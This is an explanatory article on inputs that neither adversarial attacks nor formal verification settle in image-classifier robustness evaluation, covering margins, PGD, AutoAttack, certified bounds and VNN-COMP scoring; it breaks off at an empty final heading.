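# Unresolved inputs in neural network robustness evaluation: inputs that neither attacks nor certification settle

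## The question a robustness test asks

Robustness evaluation in machine learning tests whether small changes to an input can change a model's answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A researcher can settle the question for a given picture by finding a small change that makes the network answer wrongly, or by proving that no such change exists. For some pictures both efforts fail within the available computing time. These pictures are called unresolved, because it remains unknown whether such a change exists.

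In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues trace the problem to two groups that discovered it independently in the early 2010s. Biggio and colleagues studied it as a security question and showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by slightly altering the input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and called the altered images adversarial examples. Such changes take little computation to find but seldom occur by chance unless they are large, so adding random noise to an image and checking whether the answer changes is a poor test.

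### Scores, margins and ReLU units

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel if the picture is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour. The network computes a score for each class from that list, and its answer is the class with the highest score. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) takes the simplest design, the feed-forward network, as its standard case. This network computes the scores in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes the results through rectified linear (ReLU) units. A ReLU unit computes ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer has no ReLU units and outputs the scores. Training sets the weights and constants, which stay fixed during a robustness test, and the tester can read all of them.

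Write s(k, x) for the score of class k on picture x, and y for the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

M(x) = s(y, x) − max s(k, x), the maximum running over all classes k other than y.

If a network scores a picture of a frog 5.2 for "frog" and 3.1 for the next-highest class, "cat", the margin is the difference, 2.1. The network classifies the picture correctly exactly when the margin is positive.

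### The region of allowed changes

A robustness test needs a rule for which changes count as small. The usual rule sets a perturbation radius, ε, and lets all the pixel values change at once, each by at most ε and independently of the rest. The allowed region around a picture x is then the set of all pictures x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i. This region is a box with one dimension per pixel value, called an ℓ∞ ball. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, acknowledge that it stands in for changes too slight to notice, which are hard to define. The match is rough, since rotating a picture by a few degrees can change many pixel values by far more than ε, though a person would hardly care.

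This research repeatedly uses two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. One percentage point on either full test set is therefore 100 images.

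Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1 and give the radius ε on that scale. The usual radii on MNIST are 0.1 and 0.3, both used in *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for networks trained with the aim of provable robustness. On CIFAR-10 they are 2/255 and 8/255, which let each value change by up to two or eight steps. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) also uses these two radii. A change of 0.3 is about 76 steps and easily visible, but an MNIST digit stays legible because a pure white stroke cannot drop below 0.7 and a pure black background cannot rise above 0.3. Photographs have narrower contrasts, so they tolerate much less change.

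Every robustness result depends on the radius. The box of radius 2/255 around an input lies inside the box of radius 8/255, so a proof of robustness at 8/255 also holds at 2/255, and a counterexample at 2/255 is also one at 8/255. A proof at 2/255 does not establish robustness at 8/255, however, and a counterexample at 8/255 may lie outside the smaller box.

With these pieces the question takes one line. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, state it as most of the literature does: the network is robust at x if and only if

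min M(x′) > 0, the minimum running over every x′ in the allowed region.

Since x itself lies in the region, the minimum can never exceed the margin on the original picture, and a picture that the network already gets wrong fails at once. (Some writers, Brau and colleagues among them, ask only that the answer stay the same, right or wrong. On that definition a proof can vouch for a stable mistake.)

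For a classifier with no ReLU units and two classes, the minimum takes one line of arithmetic. The margin is then a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant, so the worst allowed change moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. Raghunathan and colleagues show that this lowers the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the 3,072 weights of such a classifier on CIFAR-10 average 0.05 in absolute value. Their absolute values sum to 153.6, so at ε = 8/255 the worst change lowers the margin by about 4.8. That is enough to flip the classification of an input with a margin of 4, although each number moves by only 3% of its range.

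The formula doesn't hold for networks with ReLU units. As the picture moves through the region, some units switch between zero and non-zero output, which changes the weights that affect the result. The worst change to the picture under one pattern of switches may not be the worst under another. Finding the exact minimum becomes NP-hard, so the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger.

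### Two ways to answer

A counterexample is an allowed change that brings the margin to zero or below, and one is enough to show that the network is not robust on that input. Checking it only requires confirming that the altered picture lies in the region and running the network on it once. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for programs that check neural networks, does this for every counterexample its entrants submit. The organisers rerun the network in one fixed software set-up and allow no tolerance on whether the picture lies in the region (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An attack is a program that searches for counterexamples. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture in small steps that favour a wrong answer while keeping it inside the region.

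The other way is a certificate, a proof that the region contains no counterexample. The region holds too many pictures to check one by one. Even if we count only those that an ordinary image file can store, a CIFAR-10 photograph at 2/255 has up to five settings for each of 3,072 numbers, or up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures. The proof instead relies on a lower bound, a number that the minimum margin cannot fall below. If the lower bound is positive, so is the minimum. A verifier is a program that tries to produce a certificate or a counterexample.

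Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as bounding the minimum margin from opposite sides. The minimum can't be higher than the margin of any image an attack tries, so the attack gives an upper bound, while the verifier gives a lower one. An input is settled when both bounds fall on the same side of zero.

When an attack finds no misclassified picture, we know only that the network is right on the pictures the attack tried. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) ran a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.1 and logged the step at which each correctly classified picture was first misclassified. On an ordinarily trained network, failures clustered right after the first step. On a network trained on attacked pictures at the same radius, some failures came early and others only after many steps, so a search stopped at step five would have counted the late ones as survivors. On a third network,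 trained at ε = 0.2, many pictures survived all 20 steps, and the log cannot show whether a longer search or a different starting point would have led to their misclassification.

VNN-COMP includes a set of problems, SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples where PGD has difficulty finding them, so a failed search there does not show that no counterexample exists. A failed proof is also inconclusive. Li and colleagues note that when a verifier cannot certify an image, either the image is not robust or the method is too loose to show that it is.

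### Why researchers wanted proofs

For several years, researchers took failed attacks as evidence of robustness. Teams repeatedly proposed a defence (a way of training a network or of cleaning its inputs), showed that it withstood existing attacks, and then saw a stronger attack defeat it. Raghunathan and colleagues recall that this happened to defensive distillation and to training against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack.

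The best-known audit, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on leaving attacks like PGD without a useful gradient to follow. The counterexamples still existed, and attacks that worked around the obstacle broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. One of the two remaining defences, adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, close to 8/255, but that figure is only the share of pictures that the attacks had not beaten. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past thirteen more defences, whose developers had all tried attacks tailored to their own method. As Athalye and colleagues observe, an attacker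 needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Raghunathan and colleagues tried to end this arms race by computing a certificate and training the network to make it stronger. On MNIST, their network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images, and they proved that no attack within ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, lowered this bound to 5.8% at the same radius with a deeper network and a different relaxation (a simpler description that contains everything the network can do).

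The gap between 4.2% and 35% means that roughly 31 pictures in every hundred were classified correctly but had no certificate. An attack might break some of them. Any that survived had neither a counterexample nor a proof, so the guarantee had ended the arms race between attacks and defenses only for the pictures it covered.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "unknown" for every input would be sound. A verifier is complete if it would settle every input given unlimited time. Li and colleagues call a verifier complete if its refusal to certify guarantees that a counterexample exists, while Brau and colleagues also require it to produce the counterexample. This difference rarely matters in practice because verifiers run under time limits. A complete verifier that reaches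 its limit returns "unknown", just as an incomplete one does when its bound is too loose.

A verification method can be sound on paper while the program that implements it has bugs, so VNN-COMP penalizes wrong results heavily. Each problem in the contest consists of a network, a property to check (for instance, robustness around one image at a given ε) and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150. In the main track of the 2026 contest, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems and had one result that was wrong or lacked its counterexample, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, settled 2,637 and had 94. Such errors can go unnoticed because benchmarks seldom come with the true answers. Troxell and colleagues built test problems whose robustness they could prove by construction, ran five leading verifiers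 on them, and found an implementation bug and several issues with numerical tolerances.

### One picture, three outcomes

Suppose the frog with the margin of 2.1 is a CIFAR-10 test image, and we are testing it at ε = 2/255. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function that returns −1 for a counterexample, 1 for a proof and 0 for an inconclusive run. The verifier could return any of these values for the frog.

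In the first case, an attack lowers the margin from 2.1 to 1.2, then to 0.3, and finally to −0.2, where the network's answer becomes "cat". The result is −1, and no later method can overturn it because the altered picture is the evidence.

In the second case the attack reaches a lowest margin of 0.9, and the verifier computes a lower bound of 0.4. The true minimum lies between the two, so it is positive whatever its exact value. The result is 1, and if the verifier is sound, no attack will succeed on this frog at this radius.

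In the third case, the attack lowers the margin only to 0.3, and the verifier's first bound is −0.5. The verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each, which raises the overall bound to −0.1 before the time limit. The result is 0. The true minimum lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so it could be on either side of zero. A longer run might raise the bound above zero, or a better attack might find a picture with a margin below zero, but only one of these can happen, because the frog is either robust or not.

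## When an input counts as unresolved

An input is unresolved when the network classifies it correctly, the attack finds no counterexample, and the verifier does not certify it within the time limit. The frog is unresolved at 2/255 because the attack had lowered the margin only to 0.3 and the verifier had proved a lower bound of only −0.1 when it ran out of time.

Whether the frog is robust depends only on the network, the picture and its correct class, and the radius. Whether it is unresolved also depends on the attack and its budget (the number of steps and starting points), the verifier and its settings, the time limit, and the hardware, since a faster machine does more within the same limit. Changing any part of the test may therefore change the picture's label.

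### The same picture under different tests

Whether a check is resolved can depend on the time limit alone. ACAS Xu, one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn. The original checks on them took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP caps each benchmark at six hours in total, so the 2026 contest allowed about 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks, as Ladner and colleagues report. A check that needs an hour would time out under that limit.

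The choice of verifier matters as much. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues (2026) ran a looser and a tighter version of one verifier on an image of a handwritten 8. Each version computes a lower bound on the 8's lead over each of the other nine digits, and certifies the image only if all nine bounds are positive. Both versions ruled out eight of the digits. For the digit 2, the looser version's bound was −0.0355, so it could not certify the image. The tighter version's bound was 0.1793, so it could.

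The same work compares two verifiers on an MNIST network, a fast one based on linear programming and a slow one based on semidefinite programming (both appear in a later section). The fast one certified 14% of the pictures, the slow one 22%, and the two together 36%. At most 48% of the pictures could be robust, so the fast verifier alone left 34% unresolved, the slow one alone 26%, and both together 12%. Since 14 and 22 add up to 36, the two must have certified almost entirely different pictures. In principle the slow verifier should certify every picture the fast one does, but Maleki and colleagues explain that in practice it often failed to converge.

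An input can also lose its certificate at a larger radius. In one example in the manual for MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness*, a MATLAB function that checks classifiers, the function certifies all ten handwritten digits at a radius of 0.01. In another, with the same network and a radius of 0.1, it certifies 38 of 500 digits and returns "unproven" for the other 462.

If the network, the picture and the radius stay fixed, a longer run or a stronger attack can take an input out of the unresolved group but can't put one in, provided the verifier is sound and the tester keeps the earlier results. For example, a tester who replaced the fast verifier above with the slow one and threw away the old certificates would have lost nearly all of the 14%.

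### Lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy

Take a test set of N inputs, one network and one radius. Let C be the number of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies, R the number that are really robust, and S the number that the network classifies correctly and that survive the attack. If the verifier is sound, every certified input is robust. A robust input has no counterexample, so it survives every attack. Hence C ≤ R ≤ S, and dividing by N gives

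verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The unresolved share is the distance between the two ends:

unresolved share = (S − C) / N = empirical robust accuracy − verified accuracy.

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. An attack finds counterexamples for 180 of those 800, leaving 620 survivors, and a verifier certifies 550 of the survivors. Verified accuracy is 55%, empirical robust accuracy is 62%, and the unresolved share is 7%. True robust accuracy is between 55% and 62%, since any number of the 70 unresolved pictures may be robust. A second network with verified accuracy of 57% and empirical robust accuracy of 60% could have higher or lower true robust accuracy than the first.

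The subtraction is valid only if both figures come from the same images. If a tester attacks all 10,000 test images but verifies only the first 1,000 to save time, the difference also reflects any chance difference between those 1,000 images and the full set. The bounds also apply only to the test set. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability over the whole distribution of images, which a finite test set can only estimate.

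Maleki and colleagues give the same chain of inequalities, but they call the certified share, which is the lower end, "empirical robust accuracy" and later shorten this to "robust accuracy". Other writers use "robust accuracy" for the share that survives an attack, which is the upper end.

### A band of radii for each input

So far we have fixed the radius, but we can also fix the input and vary the radius. For the frog, let a be the largest radius at which a verifier has certified it, and b the smallest radius at which anyone has found a counterexample. Since proofs carry over to smaller radii and counterexamples to larger ones, only the radii between a and b are unresolved.

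*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, uses the term critical ε for the point where an input stops being robust. The frog's critical ε must lie between a and b. If a verifier certified the frog at 1/255, an attack succeeded at 4/255, and the critical ε is 2.6/255, then the frog is unresolved at both 2/255 and 3/255, though it is robust at the first and vulnerable at the second.

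Bosman and colleagues measured these bands for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, on up to 100 training and 100 test images per network. Excluding misclassified images left 2,301 pairs of network and image. For each pair they searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, using a complete verifier with a limit of one hour per query. They ran two queries at a time at different radii, because the answer to one often makes the other redundant. If the critical value is 0.0035, the search ends with a proof at 0.003 and a counterexample at 0.005. They record the lower radius, 0.003, and call the distance between the two radii the verification gap.

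A gap of one grid step comes from the grid, because nobody ran a query at 0.004. Only a wider gap shows that the verifier failed. For 61 of the 2,301 pairs, the verifier ran out of time or memory, or stopped with some other error, at a radius that no other query settled. Failed queries were much more common than that. While comparing five settings of the search on the training images, Bosman and colleagues ran 107,495 queries, of which 3,432 timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory. Most of these failures did not leave a gap, because a later proof at a larger radius or a counterexample at a smaller one settled the result. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, complete verification needed too much computation to give dependable results.

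The bottom of the band is easily mistaken for the critical value. In one MathWorks example, the stated goal is to find the largest change that leaves a digit's predicted class the same. The code tries 21 radii from 0 to 0.1 and picks the largest one that the function certifies, 0.06. Because the function uses an approximation, the digit may well be robust beyond 0.06.

At any given radius, the unresolved share is the share of test inputs whose band contains that radius. At radius zero there is nothing to prove, so the share is zero. It can grow with the radius, but it returns to zero once the radius is large enough for the attack to succeed on every input. A small unresolved share may therefore mean that the verifier is strong, or only that the attack succeeded on almost every input.

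### Labels that resemble it

Misclassified inputs are the easiest to separate. Their margin is zero or less before any pixel changes, so they never count as survivors. Some researchers also drop them from the total. In the example with 1,000 pictures, this raises the unresolved share from 7% (70 of 1,000) to 8.75% (70 of 800), along with both the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy.

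"Unknown", "timeout" and an error message are different ways a verifier's run can end. "Unknown" usually means that an incomplete method finished with a bound too low to prove robustness, so running the same method for longer would change nothing. A run that timed out might have succeeded with another hour. An error may have nothing to do with the input. Troxell and colleagues gave five verifiers 18 problems on networks with an attention layer, all robust by construction. Two verifiers proved all 18, and the other three proved none because they don't support that kind of network. An input that survives the attacks is unresolved after any of these outcomes, because it still has no certificate, but a tester who groups the outcomes together can't tell whether to allow more time, use a better method or update the software.

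None of these endings is sufficient by itself, because an unresolved input must also have survived an attack. The MathWorks function, for example, can label an input "unproven" without any attack having been tried. By default the function bounds the network's output over the whole region, and the procedure in the manual includes no separate search for counterexamples, so a few steps of PGD might have broken many of the 462 unproven digits. Another example in the manual does include an attack, with 100 random restarts, on a different network at radius 0.01. Of 20 digits, 4 were verified, 13 violated and 3 unproven. Those 3 are much closer to being unresolved in the sense used here, as long as the network classified them correctly.

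### Abstention in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also has inputs on which it gives no answer, but for a different reason. The method adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and answers with the class that wins the most votes. Formally, it replaces the network's classifier F by a new one,

G(x) = the class c for which the probability that F(x + noise) = c is highest.

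Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them by sampling and applies a statistical test, as Li and colleagues describe. If the vote is too close for the test to be conclusive, the method abstains. Suppose the network classifies 520 of 1,000 noisy copies of the frog image as "frog" and 480 as "cat". Tossing a fair coin 1,000 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so a test at 99.9% confidence would be inconclusive. With 100,000 noisy copies and the same proportions, the test would be conclusive, but the certified radius would be tiny.

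More samples can thus resolve an abstention, much as more time can resolve a timeout. But the abstention concerns only G, not F. F may have a counterexample close to the frog even though G has a certificate there, since a few misclassified points hardly change the vote. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, typically 0.1%, and in the most common version it covers changes of limited Euclidean length. Li and colleagues convert this length to a limit per pixel value by dividing it by the square root of the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, that square root is about 55, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 becomes about 2.3/255.

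Abstentions therefore don't belong in a count of F's unresolved inputs, and the certified accuracy of G is not a lower bound on the robust accuracy of F. For this reason, Li and colleagues compare the two kinds of method separately. Their leaderboard, which covers publications up to August 2022, lists both in the same columns and marks the probabilistic results with an asterisk. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two highest entries, 68.2% and 63.8%, are probabilistic, and the highest of the others is 60.5%.

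### Three ways of counting

Li and colleagues score a verifier by certified accuracy, the fraction of test inputs that it proves robust. An input on which the verifier times out therefore counts as a failure, just like one with a known counterexample. Attack-based leaderboards rank networks by the share of inputs that survive a fixed set of attacks, so they count every unresolved input as a success. VNN-COMP, which scores verifiers, awards no points for an instance that a verifier does not settle.

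The table applies the three conventions to the earlier 1,000 pictures, assuming for VNN-COMP that each of the 800 correctly classified pictures became one contest instance.

| Convention | The 70 unresolved pictures count as | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | failures | 55% | how many of the other pictures have a counterexample |
| Accuracy under attack | successes | 62% | how many of the survivors have a proof |
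| VNN-COMP | 0 points each | 7,300 points | whether any tool could settle the 70 |

The first two conventions also give teams different incentives. A team that wants to report high certified accuracy has good reason to look for a stronger verifier, because a weak one lowers the figure. Accuracy under attack rises when the attack is weak, so a team can report a higher figure by putting less effort into the attack.

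Certified accuracy, by contrast, can understate robustness, because a very low figure may reflect the verifier's limits more than the network's. Li and colleagues found that on larger networks, complete verifiers were too slow and many incomplete ones too loose, which resulted in almost 0% certified accuracy.

### How VNN-COMP scores an instance nobody can falsify

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers add up a tool's points on each benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool on that benchmark gets 100. The final score is the sum of these rescaled scores. An instance that no tool settles adds zero to every tool's points, including the best tool's, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The 2025 contest had two rankings, which differ in how strictly they check counterexamples. In one of them, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 on 16 benchmarks,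 the highest possible score, so no other tool did better on any of them. α,β-CROWN could have left any number of instances open and still scored 1,600, as long as its rivals left at least as many.

We also can't infer the unresolved share of a whole test set from contest results, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its instances. For a new 2026 benchmark of networks trained to be provably robust, the proposer first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on every test image, then drew 60 instances across a range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. The six-hour cap leaves an average of six minutes per instance.

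Deciding which answers are correct is harder. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that when tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. The 2026 rules keep this requirement. A claim of robustness needs no evidence that the organisers can check, and it stands unless another tool refutes it.

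Troxell and colleagues object that this treats an instance as robust whenever no tool falsifies it, which assumes that the verifiers are sound. They also write that VNN-COMP settles some disagreements by majority vote, but the published rules for 2025 and 2026 describe the burden of proof instead. The 150-point penalty deters wrong answers only where someone can show that they are wrong. A tool that answered "robust" every time it ran out of time would gain points overall if more than 15 in 16 of those answers went unrefuted, since fifteen gains of 10 points cancel one loss of 150. That condition is easy to meet on instances where counterexamples are hard to find.

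Troxell and colleagues found a bug that made a popular verifier declare some vulnerable instances robust. They knew the instances were vulnerable because they had computed the exact radius at which some small networks stop being robust and set the test radius slightly above it. The verifier mishandled conditions joined by "or", which VNN-COMP uses to encode the requirement that no input leads to any of the other classes. The developers have since fixed the bug.

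The contest does contain some instances with known answers. One benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logic puzzles into small networks. Half of the puzzles have a solution and half don't, so the right answer is known before any tool runs. In both the 2025 and 2026 reports, the organisers say they will explore using such answers as the ground truth for scoring. Ordinary image classifiers usually have no such known answers. A false certificate there distorts a ranking and also moves an input from unresolved to certified. This shrinks the unresolved share, and verified accuracy may then exceed the true robust accuracy, for which it is meant to be a lower bound.

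## Surviving an attack

Every unresolved input has survived an attack. Survival is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack searched more thoroughly, and attacks range from a single step to thousands.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD works by raising a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy. It converts the class scores into probabilities, p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), the sum running over all classes j, and then takes

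L = −log p(y), where y is the correct class.

The loss is near zero when the correct class has almost all the probability, and it rises as that share falls.

The search starts from a random picture in the allowed region. At each step the program computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value rose. It then moves every pixel value by the same amount, α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* gives the rule as

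xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))).

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. Π is the projection, which replaces a picture outside the region with the nearest one inside it. For a box, it simply clips each pixel value to its allowed range. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, uses a radius of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. With these settings, a pixel value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If its random starting value is 105 and the gradient stays positive, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

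Using only the sign of the gradient makes sense if the network is nearly linear within the box, because the worst change to a linear classifier's input moves every value by the full ε. In that case, an attack with steps of ε/4 reaches the worst corner from any starting point in at most eight steps. Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient can change direction along the way and the search needs more steps.

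The step size is a compromise, since large steps can jump over a counterexample and small ones may not get far enough. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* keeps it at a quarter of the radius for all 20 steps. Other attacks shrink it during the search. The attack in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) starts with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole box in one move, and reduces them along a cosine curve. Most testers also run the search several times from new random starting points, and an input survives only if every run fails.

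### AutoAttack and the budgets in use

A PGD result depends on the tester's choice of loss, step size and number of steps. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove those choices. It runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks. The first is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss. The second is Auto-PGD with a margin-based loss, aimed at one wrong class at a time. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that lower the margin.

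Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted queries on 13 networks under the per-pixel limit, treating each forward pass to compute scores and each backward pass to compute gradients as one query. AutoAttack used an average of 192 queries per image on a network where no images survived, and 6,691 on one where 67.8% did. Most of the queries are spent on the survivors, because AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds. On the second network this works out at nearly 10,000 queries per survivor.

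In practice, a "strong" test now means about 100 steps for a single search, or a full AutoAttack run. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a typical example, reports PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a 30-step version of Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, and AutoAttack. Some teams run a reduced test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point above the public leaderboard's. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, half a point would be some 50 images that survive the reduced test but fail the full one.

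A larger budget does not always help. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own sets of attacks, which used up to 12,000 queries per image. Under the per-pixel limit, AutoAttack's accuracies were 0.2 points lower on average, and so slightly closer to the truth, and the two differed by at most 0.9 points on any network. Under a limit on Euclidean length, the new attacks lowered accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average, and on one network for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 20.3% to 15.5%. The close agreement under the per-pixel limit is some evidence that neither set misses many counterexamples on networks of this kind, but it is weaker than it looks because both sets rely heavily on gradients and may miss the same inputs.

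### A counterexample that PGD cannot find

Consider a network with two inputs, tested on the square [−1, 1]², which is the box of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). Let its margin be

M(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(1 − 100 · max(|x₁ − 0.9|, |x₂ − 0.9|)).

A small ReLU network can compute this exactly, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The margin is 0.5 everywhere except in a square of side 0.02 around the point (0.9, 0.9), where it falls to −0.5 at the centre. The network is therefore not robust.

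Outside the dip, the gradient and its sign are exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point, however many steps it takes. It can succeed only if it starts inside the dip. The dip has an area of 0.0004 and the square an area of 4, so a random start has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in the dip. The chance that 1,000 restarts all miss is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A 50% chance of at least one start in the dip would take about 6,900 restarts.

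Starting in the dip may not be enough either. With a step of a quarter of the radius, which is 0.25 here, the first move from inside the dip jumps over the centre and onto the flat part, where the search stops. At that step size, PGD succeeds only if the starting point is already a counterexample. The counterexamples form a square of side 0.01, which a random start hits 1 time in 40,000. With a step of 0.005, PGD would reach a counterexample from anywhere inside the dip in at most two moves.

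A dip with the same proportions is much harder to find when the network has more inputs. It takes up one millionth of the region with three inputs, and 1 part in 10¹⁵⁶⁸ with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image. Square Attack would do no better, because the scores it uses are also flat outside the dip. Every failed run returns a margin of 0.5, the same as on a network with no dip.

The example is artificial, but researchers have trained ordinary kinds of network to behave similarly. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks to test whether verifiers produce false proofs. For each chosen input, they picked a random allowed change and trained the network to answer wrongly on the changed input but correctly on whatever PGD found nearby. They also limited how wrong the planted answer could be, because a large error made the counterexample easier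 to find. Finally, they ran a stronger attack and discarded every input on which it succeeded. The benchmark does not show how often attacks miss a counterexample in networks not designed to hide one.

### Local optima and misleading losses

Besides flat regions, PGD can be hindered by a loss with several peaks, because it climbs the one nearest its starting point. Suppose only the highest peak contains a counterexample, and a tenth of the starting points lead to it. Three restarts would then miss it 73% of the time, and 20 restarts 12% of the time. Madry and colleagues, who popularised PGD in 2018, found that runs from different starting points usually ended at similarly high losses, which is the main argument for trusting a modest number of restarts. Zhou and colleagues designed their networks to be exceptions.

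A third problem is that a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose an attack produces two altered versions of a picture of a frog. The network gives the first a probability of 0.40 for "frog" and 0.30 for each of two other classes. The cross-entropy is 0.92, but the answer is still "frog". It gives the second 0.45 for "frog" and 0.55 for "cat". The cross-entropy is lower, at 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first picture. An attack can avoid this by aiming at one wrong class at a time, as AutoAttack's second attack does.

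Rounding can also remove the gradient. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is p(y) − 1. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, p(y) rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class leads by about 17, and this derivative becomes zero. At leads of around 100, the terms for the other classes also round to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying every score by 100 would raise the frog's margin from 2.1 to 210 without changing any answers or removing any counterexamples, but it could stop a cross-entropy attack completely.

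*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined networks that read marks on voting ballots. Many of the networks gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1, and their gradients came out as zero. The researchers got around this by changing the loss. AutoAttack's margin-based loss divides by a gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss.

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are of little use to an attack even though counterexamples exist. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) gives two checks. Attacks with many steps should do better than attacks with one, and attacks that use gradients should do better than attacks that don't. Failing either check suggests masking, but passing both doesn't rule it out. The dip, for example, passes both because every attack fails on it equally.

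### Inputs that fail late or never

A tester might be able to tell robust survivors from those that a longer search would break if the two groups behaved differently during the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* looked for such differences in 20-step attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images per network from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Under attack at radius 0.2, the network trained at radius 0.1 kept 8.4% accuracy and the one trained at radius 0.2 kept 68.2%.

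That difference was hard to see in the attack paths. In the recorded runs, at radius 0.1, the average loss after 20 steps was 0.39 for one network and 0.44 for the other. The study also compared the gradient's directions at consecutive steps, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Early in the attack, this measure was 0.76 for the weaker network and only 0.20 for the stronger one, so a smooth path doesn't indicate robustness. The step at which images failed did distinguish the two networks.

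The average loss levelled off before step 20, which the study takes as a sign that 20 steps are enough. But an average can hide late failures, and some of the weaker network's images failed only after many steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* argues that vulnerable images usually fail early and that extra steps add little on robust ones. The paper's half-point gap is consistent with this, and roughly measures how many images a shorter test misses on networks without masking.

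*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against one-step attacks continues to withstand them while its accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, falls to about 0%.

### Published figures that fell

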